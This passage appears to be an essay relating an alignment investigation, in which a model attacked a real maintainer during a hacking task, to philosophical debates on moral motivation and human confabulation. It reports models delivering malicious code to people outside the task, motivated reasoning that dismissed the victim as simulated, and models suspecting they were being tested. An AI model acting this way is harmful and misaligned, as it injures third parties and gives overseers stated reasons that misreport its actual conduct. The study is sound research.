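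During the attack, the model wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known better. They replayed the incident without internet access. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer.

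The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

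Philosophers have long disputed whether someone can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and have no motivation to do it. R. M. Hare held that a person who sincerely accepts that she ought to do something will do it if she can. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) defends a weaker claim, that she will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. David Brink and other "externalists" reply with the example of the amoralist, who knows what morality requires and does not care.

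An externalist could treat Mythos 5 as a kind of amoralist, whose moral judgement is real but does not motivate it. Hare would probably have said that it made no moral judgement. He thought people sometimes use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what others think they ought to do. A model that has read a lot of human writing would be very good at reporting which acts people call harmful.

But the experiment may not contain the kind of conflict they disagree about. The model answered the question in one run and attacked in another, both starting from the same summary, so it may never have made the judgement in the run where it attacked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real harm. Similarly, if Ana does not think of her promise when her manager calls, her failure is one of attention, since she would immediately and sincerely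 say that she ought to keep it if somebody asked her.

When the models did consider harm, they often wrote that the target was simulated, which removed the conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them.

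The researchers call this motivated reasoning, which is close to what Richard Holton means by weakness of will, as when Ana talks herself out of her resolution. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect. After a separate incident with the same model, Anthropic examined its training and could not find a single root cause. It did find that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time.

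The gap between what a model says about hacking and what it does can be described simply in reinforcement learning terms. Being asked a direct question is a very different state from being in the middle of a long hacking task, and the definition of a policy does not require the action in one state to fit the verdict given in another. People expect this consistency of each other and regard its absence as hypocrisy or weakness, but a model will have it only if training happens to produce it.

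### What stated reasons add to behaviour

A model's stated reasons can still add to what its behaviour reveals. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. The last column of the table gives the reason each model most often wrote when it did not go through with an attack.

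| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
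| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, while Opus 5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 went no further, it mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult. If that was what stopped it, it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. In the replays of the original incident, GPT-5.5 often attacked and Opus 5.5 did not. This suggests that the models' stated reasons gave some information about what they would do elsewhere, although GPT-5.5's preparations were also evidence that it might attack.

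The good results are harder to interpret. The newer Claude models wrote that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model might therefore write that an attack is out of bounds because the attack would harm someone, or because it has recognised a test in which that is the right answer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

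### How people explain themselves

People also give reasons that did not influence their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible cause for their choices, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual cause.

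In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more striking effect called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked was not wearing any.

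These experiments used trivial choices between similar options. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair of stockings, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Ana has thought about her promise for two days and could still be right about why she is helping, but the results show that a sincere and fluent explanation is weak evidence on its own.

Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons after the fact can be useful. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which may suit their circumstances without involving any reasoning. When a person invents beliefs and desires that would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them, she puts some of what made the behavior suitable into a form she can reason with. Suppose Ana has always kept her promises out of habit. When asked why, she says that her friends should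 be able to rely on her. This was not her reason before, but if she now accepts it, she may also start replying to messages on time, which the habit didn't cover.

Cushman's argument depends on the habit having been good. If Ana had always let people down and justified it by saying that everybody should look after themselves, adopting that reason would make her worse.

### How far the parallel goes

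The hint experiments cannot show by themselves that models never act on their stated reasons. The shoppers and the people with the photographs also left out influences or invented reasons, but nobody concludes that they don't reason. People can explain one choice wrongly and still make others for the reasons they give.

The comparison with the shoppers is also imperfect because they explained choices they had already made. A model writes its chain of thought before its final answer, so the text can help produce that answer. This strengthens the case for calling written reasoning deliberation, at least on hard tasks, but it also makes a false reason more dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as Mythos 5 got further with the task, it became more likely to write that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this claim.

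On Cushman's account, the invented reason must also last. Ana benefits from saying that her friends should be able to rely on her because she later applies that reason to other situations. What a model writes stays in its state for the rest of the task, but does not usually change the model itself unless developers train on the text. If they do, training reinforces the text when the task goes well, whether or not the reason in it was good. Ana's reason has to survive other tests, since it may conflict with her other beliefs, or her friend may repeat it to her the next time she thinks of cancelling.
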